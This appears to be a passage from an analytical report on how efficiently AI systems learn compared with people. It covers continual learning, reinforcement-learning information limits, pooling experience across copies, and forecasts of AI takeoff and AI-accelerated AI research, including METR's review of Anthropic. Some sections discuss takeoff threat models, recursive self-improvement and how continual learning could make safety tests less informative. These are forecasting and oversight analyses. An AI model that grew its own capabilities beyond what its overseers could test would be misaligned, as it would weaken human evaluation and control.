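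Researchers have recently tried to make smaller or better-targeted changes to models. Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a model a large table of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for each token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots it used unusually heavily for those facts. The model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent with this method, compared with 71 per cent with a popular method that trains a small add-on and 89 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

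How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on other people's answers, even when both teach the new task equally well. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, so it tends to find a solution close to what it already does. This explanation fits the Romansh translation experiment, in which fine-tuning damaged performance on unrelated languages and reinforcement learning improved it.

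In 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues used the same idea to make in-context learning last. They put a demonstration of a task in a model's input, which temporarily made the model better at the task, then trained the same model to behave that way without the demonstration. If this works at scale, a model could learn quickly from its input during the day and be trained overnight to store what it learned in its parameters.

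Another approach lets the model write its own training material. Zweiger and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for rewriting passages in the form most useful for its later training. With this method, the model correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages without seeing them again, up from 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. But it did worse on earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

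None of these experiments resembles years of work in a changing job. In Patel's September discussion, Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still treated continual learning as unsolved. He said that if AI has not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reason would be a failure to solve continual learning, together with poor generalisation.

### How little one attempt can teach

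Companies have taught models most of their recent skills by reinforcement learning, which can extract very little information from a long attempt. Suppose a model works for hours on a program, writes 100,000 tokens and learns only whether the program passed. If its chance of success was p, the result carries on average

−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) bits

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives a model 1 bit of information when the chance of success is one half, and less at any other chance. When the chance is 1 per cent, the result gives about 0.08 bits on average, and the model needs an average of 100 attempts to succeed once. In pre-training, each token of text might supply 4 bits, so 100,000 tokens might supply 400,000 bits.

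A single result also doesn't show which decisions caused it. Simple reinforcement learning makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes the model later corrected, so the useful steps stand out only over many attempts. A person who spent a day on the same program would remember the error messages and which of three ideas had failed. A model can also use such details while they are in its input, which helps explain why, in Botos and colleagues' games, reasoning models needed far fewer steps than programs that learned from rewards.

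Counting bits understates the value of reinforcement learning in one respect. The single bit from each attempt shows whether the model's own method works, whereas most of the information in a page of text concerns the choice of words. Attempts also become more informative as models improve. When pre-training raises the chance of success from 1 per cent to 50, each attempt yields 12 times as much information.

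The method can still take little time when a computer can supply the practice. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that AlphaZero surpassed human champions in days, while a champion needs years of training. But an AI learning to edit videos for Patel can't practice this way, because he can't give his opinion on a million of them.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that this inefficiency would greatly increase the compute needed for progress. He estimated that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning on long tasks reduces the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He also judged from published charts that performance improves slowly as companies add compute. Achieving another improvement as large as the step between GPT generations through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million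 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That would require a million data centres and about five years of the world's electricity.

The electricity figure is about right if one accepts the factor of a million. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and current chips perform roughly 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, so

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> / 10<sup>12</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules ≈ 140,000 terawatt-hours

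The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year.

Later progress is strong evidence against the idea that the compute required would halt improvement. Between March and September 2026, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.2 per cent to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, and its models began to solve famous problems in mathematics. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a millionfold increase takes more than eight years. So either the gains came largely from other sources, such as better pre-training and better exercises, or reinforcement learning became much more productive than the charts suggested.

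Companies don't publish enough to show which is the case, so Ord's estimate of the cost of relying on reinforcement learning alone may still be right. The estimate matters most for skills that few customers need, such as knowing one employer's taste.

### Does varied training make a faster learner?

Even if training is inefficient, it could produce a model that learns new tasks efficiently, provided that training on many different tasks also teaches the model how to learn. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent shows that this is possible within one simulated world, where it trained on a pool of billions of tasks and then learned new ones in minutes. The argument that human-level AI will mainly lack experience depends most on whether this happens more widely.

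*Game2Player* trained small models on a wide collection of games, then tested them on a separate set that shared no games or tasks with the first. Their scores rose by more than 20 points. This shows that the training transferred to new games, but the models may not need fewer attempts to learn a new game. They could have scored higher just by knowing more about how games work.

OpenAI's newer models learned faster on Learn2Play. Between early and late attempts, GPT-5 Mini improved by 9 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.5 and GPT-6 Astra by 24. None had seen the rules, and Astra improved most despite starting from a higher level. The reasoning models in Botos and colleagues' study explored unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, although they had learned to reason mostly on mathematics and code. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because newer models differ in size, training text and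 design as well as in the variety of their training.

Researchers who train models interpret the evidence differently. Millidge doubts that models will remain good only at what developers train them to do, because he already sees gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, describes a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people but begins to seem dumb after a month of use, because its weakest abilities and its poor judgment of its own work limit everything else it does. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, says much depends on how far current training methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

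Patel's position is between these. He calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, but points out that it is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, including things nobody trained it for specifically. He expects training aimed at a few measurable fields to keep producing general gains.

The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3, published in the spring, was more pessimistic. It argued that a model's reasoning, unlike a human's, remains tied to the fields its training covered, and that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. By September, the claim no longer held for small puzzle worlds. Researchers could test it directly for other kinds of work by taking models that are equally good at a set of familiar jobs but differ in how varied their training tasks were, then counting how many corrections each needs in a job that is new to all of them.

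## How quickly could an AI gather the experience it lacks?

An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still need a lot of practice. People take months or years to become fully productive in a job, and about a decade to reach the top of a demanding field. An AI might shorten this by thinking faster and dividing the practice among many copies, but neither helps much when it has to wait for results.

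### How long people take

Some skills take only hours to learn, like steering the remote-controlled robots described in *Foom & Doom 1*, but expertise takes much longer. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993) that people need at least ten years of intense practice to perform at an international level. Chess players who learned the rules after age 11 took 11.7 years to become international masters, and those who started younger took 16.5. Composers averaged about 20 years from first studying music to their first outstanding piece.

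The best violinists in the same research had practised for more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 hours for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. People vary far too much for a single figure to apply to everyone, though popular books turned this finding into a rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a survey of 90 chess players in Buenos Aires, in which those who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. The amount of experience a person needs can therefore vary nearly eightfold even for one skill.

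*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies covering more than 11,000 participants. In the corrected results reported by Hambrick and colleagues, the amount of practice explained 14 per cent of the variation in performance overall. It explained 24 per cent in games, 23 per cent in music and 20 per cent in sports, but only 5 per cent in education and 1 per cent in the professions.

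Surgeons still need practice. If every surgeon needs five years of training and gets it, the training explains none of the differences between them, though none of them could operate without it. The figure for the professions is also weak evidence because it comes from only seven results covering 321 people.

Time spent on a job doesn't guarantee improvement either. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of typesetters who, after around ten years of routine work, were still performing far below what they could do. When their employer offered a bonus for better work, they improved by 58 to 97 per cent within 20 weeks. An AI that merely did a job at high speed might also stop improving early, unless it looked for its mistakes and practised the parts it did badly.

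Expertise also tends to stay within its field. Experts remember typical material from their own subject far better than other people do, but they lose this advantage when the material is arranged at random. An AI that learned as people do would therefore have to repeat much of the practice in each new field.

Ordinary jobs take less time to learn. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which managers at Danish firms estimated how long someone with no relevant experience would take to reach their maximum productivity in the firm's most common occupation, usually an entry-level job. About half said one year was enough, while 40 per cent said at least three years and 10 per cent at least five. These are opinions, not measurements of output, but studies of particular workplaces also find that people can learn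 simple jobs fairly quickly. The economist Andrew Weiss found that new production workers improved a lot in their first few months but not noticeably after six months.

Experience elsewhere replaces only some of this learning. In the Danish jobs that took many years to master, one or two years of similar work at another firm saved as much time in learning the job, but further years saved less. In jobs that were quicker to master, experience elsewhere was a poor substitute. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) found that adapting a newly hired skilled worker cost firms about €3,100 in training and lost output, or 1.3 months' pay. These workers already knew their trade, so much of the cost probably came from learning how the new firm did things.

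### Speed and copies

Suppose that a skill takes a person 10,000 hours of practice, and that experience adds up perfectly, so that a hundred copies with one hour each know as much as one copy with a hundred hours. A hundred copies that each practise at ten times human speed would then need

10,000 hours / (100 copies × 10) = 10 hours

An AI that needed a thousand times as much practice could still finish in 10 hours if its owner ran 100,000 copies instead of 100. In this ideal case, poor sample efficiency makes learning more expensive without making it slower.

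Now suppose that the skill takes only 50 trials, but each depends on the result of the one before, and each result takes a week to arrive. A brewer who adjusts a recipe after tasting each batch is in roughly this position. The AI would need 50 weeks, however fast it thought. Copies of the AI could brew many versions at once, which might reduce the number of rounds, depending on how far parallel trials can replace sequential ones.

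### The limit on parallel learning

For neural networks, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out an approximate answer. Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error on each one, and applies the average change. A single example gives only a rough idea of the best direction, because part of what it suggests is peculiar to that example. Averaging over a larger batch removes more of this noise. The progress from one step is about

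greatest possible progress / (1 + n / B)

where B is the number of examples in the batch and n, the noise scale, measures how much the examples disagree. When B is much smaller than n, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. Twice as many chips can then finish the training in half the time for the same total compute, as OpenAI explains in its account of the work. When B equals n, a step makes half of the greatest possible progress, and when B is nine times n, it makes nine-tenths. Beyond that, more examples contribute almost nothing. The only way to improve further is to take the step and see what the errors look like from the new position.

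Over a whole training run, this gives

(S / S<sub>min</sub> − 1) × (E / E<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

The trade-off between training steps and examples is (S/S<sub>min</sub> − 1)(E/E<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1, where S is the number of steps the model takes to reach a given level of performance and E is the number of examples it processes. S<sub>min</sub> is the fewest steps that could be enough with unlimited examples, and E<sub>min</sub> is the fewest examples that could be enough with unlimited steps. To come within 10 per cent of the fewest steps, a developer has to make the first bracket 0.1. The second must then be 10, so the training takes 11 times the fewest possible examples.

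The table applies the formula to an invented job that takes at least 1,000 steps and at least a million examples to learn. Each example is one day of work by one copy, and the AI updates its parameters each night.

| Copies at work | Steps | Examples | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 5.5 years |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million | 3 years |
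| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million | 2.8 years |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 saves nearly 25 years, while increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves three months and takes nine times as much work.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, language, video games and other tasks, and it fitted most training runs well. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 images for a simple image task to at least 10 million observations for a version of the strategy game Dota 2 with teams of five, though they lacked the computing power to measure the full trade-off for that game. Harder tasks generally allowed larger batches, and the useful size often grew tenfold or more during training, as the model finished learning the easy patterns. Training an AI with many copies would therefore probably benefit from more copies on a difficult job than on an easy one.

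Larger amounts of data also allow larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that other researchers fitted to language models:

largest efficient batch ≈ 22.91 × D<sup>0.47</sup> tokens

where D is the total number of training tokens. With batches of this size, training on a billion tokens takes about 2,600 steps and training on 100 billion takes about 29,500, so a hundred times as much data requires only about 11 times as many steps.

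If learning a job followed the same law, an AI that needed a thousand times as much experience as a person would need about 39 times as many rounds. The brewer's 50 weekly trials would become nearly 2,000 and take about 37 years, though the extra rounds would hardly matter if each took a second. The law describes models that read text, so these figures are only an illustration. They suggest that copies can make up for most of a slow learner's need for data, but not for all the extra rounds of trial and error.

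The formula describes only learning by gradients, which are calculated changes to a model's parameters. A scientist may abandon a theory after one well-chosen experiment, while a network usually needs thousands of small adjustments to change its behaviour. A model can also take many steps on records it already has, as fast as its chips allow, and has to wait only when it needs to see how the world responds to its changed behaviour. The table therefore overestimates the time needed for any job in which old records remain useful. It also doesn't show how well the finished model handles new cases, because McCandlish and colleagues mainly measured performance on the training material.

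### How copies could pool what they learn

For their experience to add up, copies of an AI need a way to combine what each one learns. People share what they learn slowly, through conversation, training courses and manuals. As Patel pointed out to Sutskever, people can't merge their minds, but copies of a model might be able to.

The simplest method is for copies to share written notes. A note one copy writes in the evening is available to every other copy the next morning. But mistakes spread just as fast. If a thousand copies had read the mistaken advice about making gems on Learn2Play Bench, perhaps none of them would have tried the combination that worked.

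Copies can also combine changes to their parameters. Developers already do this when they train a large model. Each group of chips processes part of a batch, and the system averages the results. The same method also works for experience in a simulated world. When OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, tens of thousands of games ran in parallel, and each update drew on more than a million moments of play.

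In these cases the copies start every step with identical parameters, but copies working in different offices would train separately for longer. McMahan and colleagues at Google showed in 2017 that copies on separate devices can train on their own data for a while before a server averages their parameters, which reduced the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100. However, Zhao and colleagues found in 2018 that accuracy could fall by up to 55 per cent when each device had examples of only one category. Giving every device the same small sample of data recovered part of the lost accuracy. These tasks were simple by present standards, but an AI workforce would face a similar difficulty, since a copy in a law firm and a copy in a bakery would have very different experiences.

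A third method is distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce what several others have learned. Patel credits Beren Millidge with the idea that specialised agents might learn on the job and then pass what they learned to a central "hive mind" model. Each agent would have a small core of general reasoning ability and only the knowledge its job required. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports part of this idea, because a single model kept most of the advantage of a group of eight. But all eight had trained on the same text. A central model that learned from a thousand different jobs would have to add new skills without losing earlier ones, which is the unsolved part of continual learning.

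Pooling experience helps most with rare events. Suppose a fault occurs in one in 10,000 boiler repairs. An engineer who does 1,100 repairs a year will see it about once every nine years. A thousand copies of an AI, each controlling a robot that does five repairs a day, will see it every two days on average. If the copies can share what they learn, each will soon know more about rare faults than any engineer could learn in a career.

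Pooling experience across copies helps least with local knowledge. What one copy learns about a client's taste is useless to copies with other clients, and the client may forbid the company to share it. Within one firm, however, pooling could shorten the time new employees spend learning how the firm works. Patel expects that a new AI worker could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and acquire the skills of the AI workers already there. That would probably remove much of the adaptation cost that German firms pay, except where only human colleagues have the knowledge.

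### Can thinking replace observation?

A very capable AI might need fewer trials because it would learn more from each one. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in his 2008 short story "That Alien Message". In the story, a civilisation of very intelligent people slowly receives a series of images from outside its universe. By thinking about each image for years, its scientists work out a great deal about the world the images came from. The story suggests that human scientists use only a small part of the information in their observations. According to Yudkowsky, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it saw the third frame.

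*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* rejects this claim. Suppose someone has three siblings and says only that the first is male and the second is female. No intelligence, however great, could work out the sex of the third, because the statement doesn't contain that information. Similarly, three images of an apple are consistent with countless laws of physics, and nobody could tell from them that the apple was falling without already knowing something about light and three-dimensional space.

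Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would consider the theory, not that it would know the theory was true. Both sides are discussing a mind that starts with almost no knowledge, whereas a human-level AI would already know physics and would usually be looking for something much smaller than such a theory.

Suppose one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty, and a week-long test can show whether any chosen group of parts contains the fault. Checking the parts one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. Testing half of the parts, then half of those still under suspicion, and so on, finds the fault within ten weeks. No strategy, however intelligent, can guarantee finding it in nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations, fewer than the number of parts. Solomonoff's limit on errors has a similar basis.

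Testing identical machines in parallel can also shorten the wait. If ten machines have the same fault, the AI can number the parts in binary and use each machine to test a different digit, all in the same week. Good reasoning reduced the wait from ten years to ten weeks, and parallel testing reduces it to one week, but the AI still can't find out anything until the first results arrive.

In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to arguments like Yudkowsky's. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He argued that researchers also need experiments, and that faster thinking doesn't make living cells grow or age faster.

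Kelly is right that each result takes a minimum amount of time, but that doesn't determine how many results a learner needs. Human researchers run many uninformative experiments, and months may pass between experiments while they raise money or write up their work. An AI could save much of that time even if cells grew no faster.

An AI could also look for earlier signs of whether it is succeeding. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Similarly, a doctor might use a blood test after two weeks to judge a treatment meant to prevent relapse within six months. But someone first has to establish that the test predicts relapse, which takes six months unless old medical records already show whether it does.

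Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, raise a different objection, that much useful knowledge comes only from putting a system to use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, release a system on a small scale, find out where it fails, correct it and then expand. Patel similarly thinks that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and fixed the failures they noticed.

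This is the stronger objection, because sometimes the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody can know how customers will react to a new kind of product until some of them have tried it, and simulating their reactions accurately would require knowing much of the answer already. Still, the amount of use a system needs depends on how well it learns. An AI that understood the cause of each failure might correct a whole class of failures at once, while a weaker learner would have to see every variation. Sutskever also expects even a superintelligent learner to go through a period of trial and error at work, so the disagreement is mainly about how long that period would last.

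### How soon results arrive

The wait for results varies much more between jobs than the time people need to learn them. The table lists rough waits for five illustrative kinds of work and how long 50 rounds in sequence would take.

| Work | What the learner waits for | Wait | Fifty rounds | What limits the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A program checks the proof | 1 minute | 50 minutes | Chips |
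| Programming | Automated tests pass or fail | 10 minutes | 8 hours | Chips |
| Designing web pages | Enough visitors buy or leave | 1 week | 1 year | Visitors |
| Preventing relapse | Patients relapse or stay well | 6 months | 25 years | Patients |
| Breeding crops | The harvest comes in | 1 year | 50 years | Land |

In mathematics and programming, an AI can get results quickly and make as many attempts as its owner can pay for. Lower in the table, results take longer and attempts are scarcer. A thousand copies of an AI surgeon would need a thousand patients, and a hospital wouldn't let them operate alone while they were inexperienced. Sutskever expects rapid economic growth from AI that learns on the job, but says the speed is hard to predict because the world is very big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

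Results also differ in how reliably they show whether a decision was good. In Macnamara et al.'s original analysis, practice explained 24 per cent of the variation in performance at highly predictable activities, such as running, 12 per cent at moderately predictable ones, such as fencing, and 4 per cent at unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. How an emergency ends depends partly on luck, so each case teaches little. Copies of an AI are especially useful here, because they can gather many cases, and averaging over these reduces the effect of luck. Copies help much less with delay. An AI could make a million predictions today about share prices in ten years, but it would still have to wait ten years to find out which were right.

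In most jobs, some feedback comes quickly and some slowly. A new teacher learns within seconds whether a joke has worked, within a day whether the class understood a lesson, and after a year or more whether the course prepared the pupils for the next one. With enough pupils, an AI could become good within days at the parts of teaching that get quick feedback, but its judgment of whole courses would improve much more slowly.

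Human teachers have the same problem. After 20 years, a teacher has seen the results of only about 20 school years, and has probably also learned a lot about planning courses from colleagues and books. An AI with human-level learning should need no more direct experience than that to match the teacher, and it could start with records from thousands of schools. To become much better than any teacher at planning courses, it might have to try methods that nobody has used and wait until the end of the school year to see the results.

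## What does the answer change in forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters who agree that AI systems learn less efficiently than people still make predictions that differ by decades. Some expect a single discovery to close the gap very quickly, while others expect the gap to hold AI back for a long time. Which group is right affects how long takeoff (the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it) would last, and whether governments could slow AI down by controlling chips.

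### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes thinks the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and that researchers will eventually find it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the resulting AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The range starts at zero because a single training run might take a system from one to the other within a week. He expects training from scratch to take only a couple of weeks, so researchers wouldn't have to wait long between attempts.

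Byrnes guesses that this transition would take at most 30 person-years of research, which a team of 15 could do in two years. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, allows millions of person-years for the same transition.

Byrnes defends his low figure by challenging anyone who expects a slow takeoff to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. Once the core works, developers could add more simulated neurons, run them faster and merge what different copies learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

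A commenter on the essay thinks inefficiency would be such an obstacle. The commenter estimates, based on a program that learned Go, that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the first human-level system already used the world's largest cluster, and compute grew fivefold a year, that increase would take about two to three and a half years. If the first system ran on ten chips, its developers could get the same increase immediately by renting more. Byrnes's forecast of a short takeoff therefore depends heavily on his low estimate of the compute required.

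The takeoff he describes would be sudden, but it might not come soon. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, concludes from the same gap that AGI is far off. In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, that nobody knows how to make current systems do this, and that more data can't make up for it because much of the data doesn't exist. For example, because of privacy, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, and even professors struggle to show students what one looks like, so an AI that needed a thousand times as many examples as a student could never get them.

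Parts of this case now look weaker. Bouchard calculated that people learn StarCraft more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar, but used the doubtful figure of 60,000 years of self-play. With 13,300 years, the same method gives about 580 times. Bouchard also argued that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The point about scarce data holds up better, though the best models can now learn some unfamiliar games in as few moves as people do.

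Bouchard's confidence is also hard to justify. If nobody knows how to build an efficient learner, we can't know how long it will take to find out. Byrnes has said that Bouchard's view of the gap and his own sound compatible, since both think that current algorithms lack something fundamental. They differ mainly over how soon someone might find it and how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

The essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons rejects this shared premise. Its author would close the rest of the gap with known techniques, which generally take more compute, and so expects uneven progress, in which AI might become superhuman at programming well before it has a lasting memory of its own experience.

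### Would control of chips still matter?

If Byrnes is right about compute, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method became known. He therefore thinks that knowing where the large data centres are and what they are running would help governments only slightly. The research that worries him is done in small, openly published experiments, and he considers regulation of it too unlikely to be worth discussing. A group with a long lead might keep its algorithm secret and use the time for safety tests, but he expects this to lengthen takeoff by months at best.

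The essay on unfair comparisons reaches the opposite conclusion. If training an AGI takes at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer card, chip controls would remain useful. The author thinks that even if a finished AGI could run on one such card, it probably couldn't make itself much more capable there, because serious continual learning would take more compute.

However, a thousand times the compute of a gaming card is little by the standards of AI companies. In a year, a thousand such cards could do less than a hundredth of the computation in Grok 4's training. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would miss a project of that size. Controls on chips would work best if efficient learning needed far more compute than the essay's minimum.

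Fast learning would also make safety tests less informative. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that an AI that learns continually might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A regulator would then need to know how quickly the system learns, as well as what it can do when tested.

### Growth through deployment

AI could also improve rapidly by doing jobs, without new research. In December 2025, Patel expected this to be the main source of progress once AGI existed. Copies working in many occupations would pass what they learned to a central model. As the model improved, it would attract more customers, whose work would provide more experience.

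The speed of this cycle depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a company has 100 copies working in each of 1,000 occupations, and each job takes a person six months to learn. Suppose also that the copies work at human speed and pool their experience perfectly. If the AI learns as efficiently as a person, the copies will gather enough experience for all 1,000 jobs in under two days. If it needs a thousand times as much experience, they will take five years. The company could cut this to six months by using a million copies instead of 100,000, but customers would have to employ a million copies that were still bad at their jobs. An AI that learns slowly can therefore grow this way only where its earlier training makes it useful from the start.

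Byrnes doubts that language models could improve indefinitely by training on their own work. He expects them to make mistakes, learn those mistakes as facts and make worse ones. One reply is that working agents would also run experiments and have people review their results, which would correct some errors. Such correction seems more likely to succeed in programming, where tests catch many mistakes, than in a field like management consulting, where a client may never learn that the advice was wrong.

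Patel expected rivals to catch up with the first company to make progress on continual learning. He accepted that a company would win if it produced a complete solution from nowhere, because experience would improve its model and a better model would get more experience. But he expected the first version to be early and limited. Rivals would try it, work out how it was done and soon release a slightly better one. He pointed out that other supposed advantages of this kind, such as more users or more synthetic data, had done little to reduce competition, and that the leading companies kept overtaking one another every month or so. He wasn't sure why, but suggested staff poaching, rumours and reverse engineering as possible reasons.

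A rival that copies a company's method still lacks the experience that company has collected. The rival can collect enough of its own in days if the method is efficient, but the gap matters much more if each job takes 500 years of combined work to learn. The first company is therefore more likely to keep its lead if its AI is good enough to employ but still needs a lot of data to learn.

Byrnes thinks superintelligence may arrive while its developers are still testing it, and he doesn't expect growth through deployment to come first. Training would be so cheap that a small team would have little need for revenue, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers.

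### Slow learners that invent fast ones

Byrnes and Bouchard both expect people to make the crucial discovery about learning. But an AI that learns slowly might make it instead, if a company trained it heavily in AI research, where computers can check many of the results. A new system built on that discovery would learn other jobs quickly.

In this scenario, how much experience AI needs in medicine or video editing hardly matters at first, because it has to become good at only one field, where it can get a lot of practice quickly.

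In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Eleven months earlier, in December 2025, he had called this very implausible. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says that for a year and a half he has been one of the main people arguing that current models' poor learning limits their usefulness. He still holds that view, but he no longer thinks poor learning will keep the models from doing AI research.

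Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

Patel also thinks AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand ideas, so a long list of solved conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies want anything that makes training more efficient or models smarter, whether or not a theory explains it. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism at its centre. If progress often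 comes from combining known ideas and testing them persistently, AI could do a lot of that work.

Discoveries made on narrow problems may also apply more widely. Patel notes that the transformer's inventors wanted better machine translation, and that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems. Both proved useful for much more. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

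Cindy Wu, a critic Patel answers in the same discussion, says he skips the difficult step of defining a measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating. Someone has to do this before the system can improve on the measure, and she thinks it is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how soon a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

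The last two measure learning itself, so a company could direct automated researchers at the learning gap without first working out what to measure. But a good measure doesn't make a problem easy, as the slow progress on the BabyLM Challenge shows.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

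The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

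Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

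If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms. Let c be how much larger training runs contributed to the old rate of progress, and a how much better algorithms contributed. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

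(2 × (a + c) − c) / a = 2 + c / a

This is 2.5 if c is half of a and 3 if they are equal. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that this compute and researchers' labour matter equally, so that progress on algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times as much labour. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

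The result depends heavily on the first number. If progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a speed-up of about three times before the adjustment for harder ideas. That would still be a large change in how research works, but a much weaker sign of an imminent takeoff.

Patel also cites the companies' own figures. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most spent about $1,000 a day on internal coding agents at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures show that researchers rely on AI far more than before, but don't measure how much faster researchers make discoveries.

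In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It says AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. The finding is consistent with a large speed-up in tasks such as programming, because faster programming doesn't help much if researchers then have to wait for experiments.

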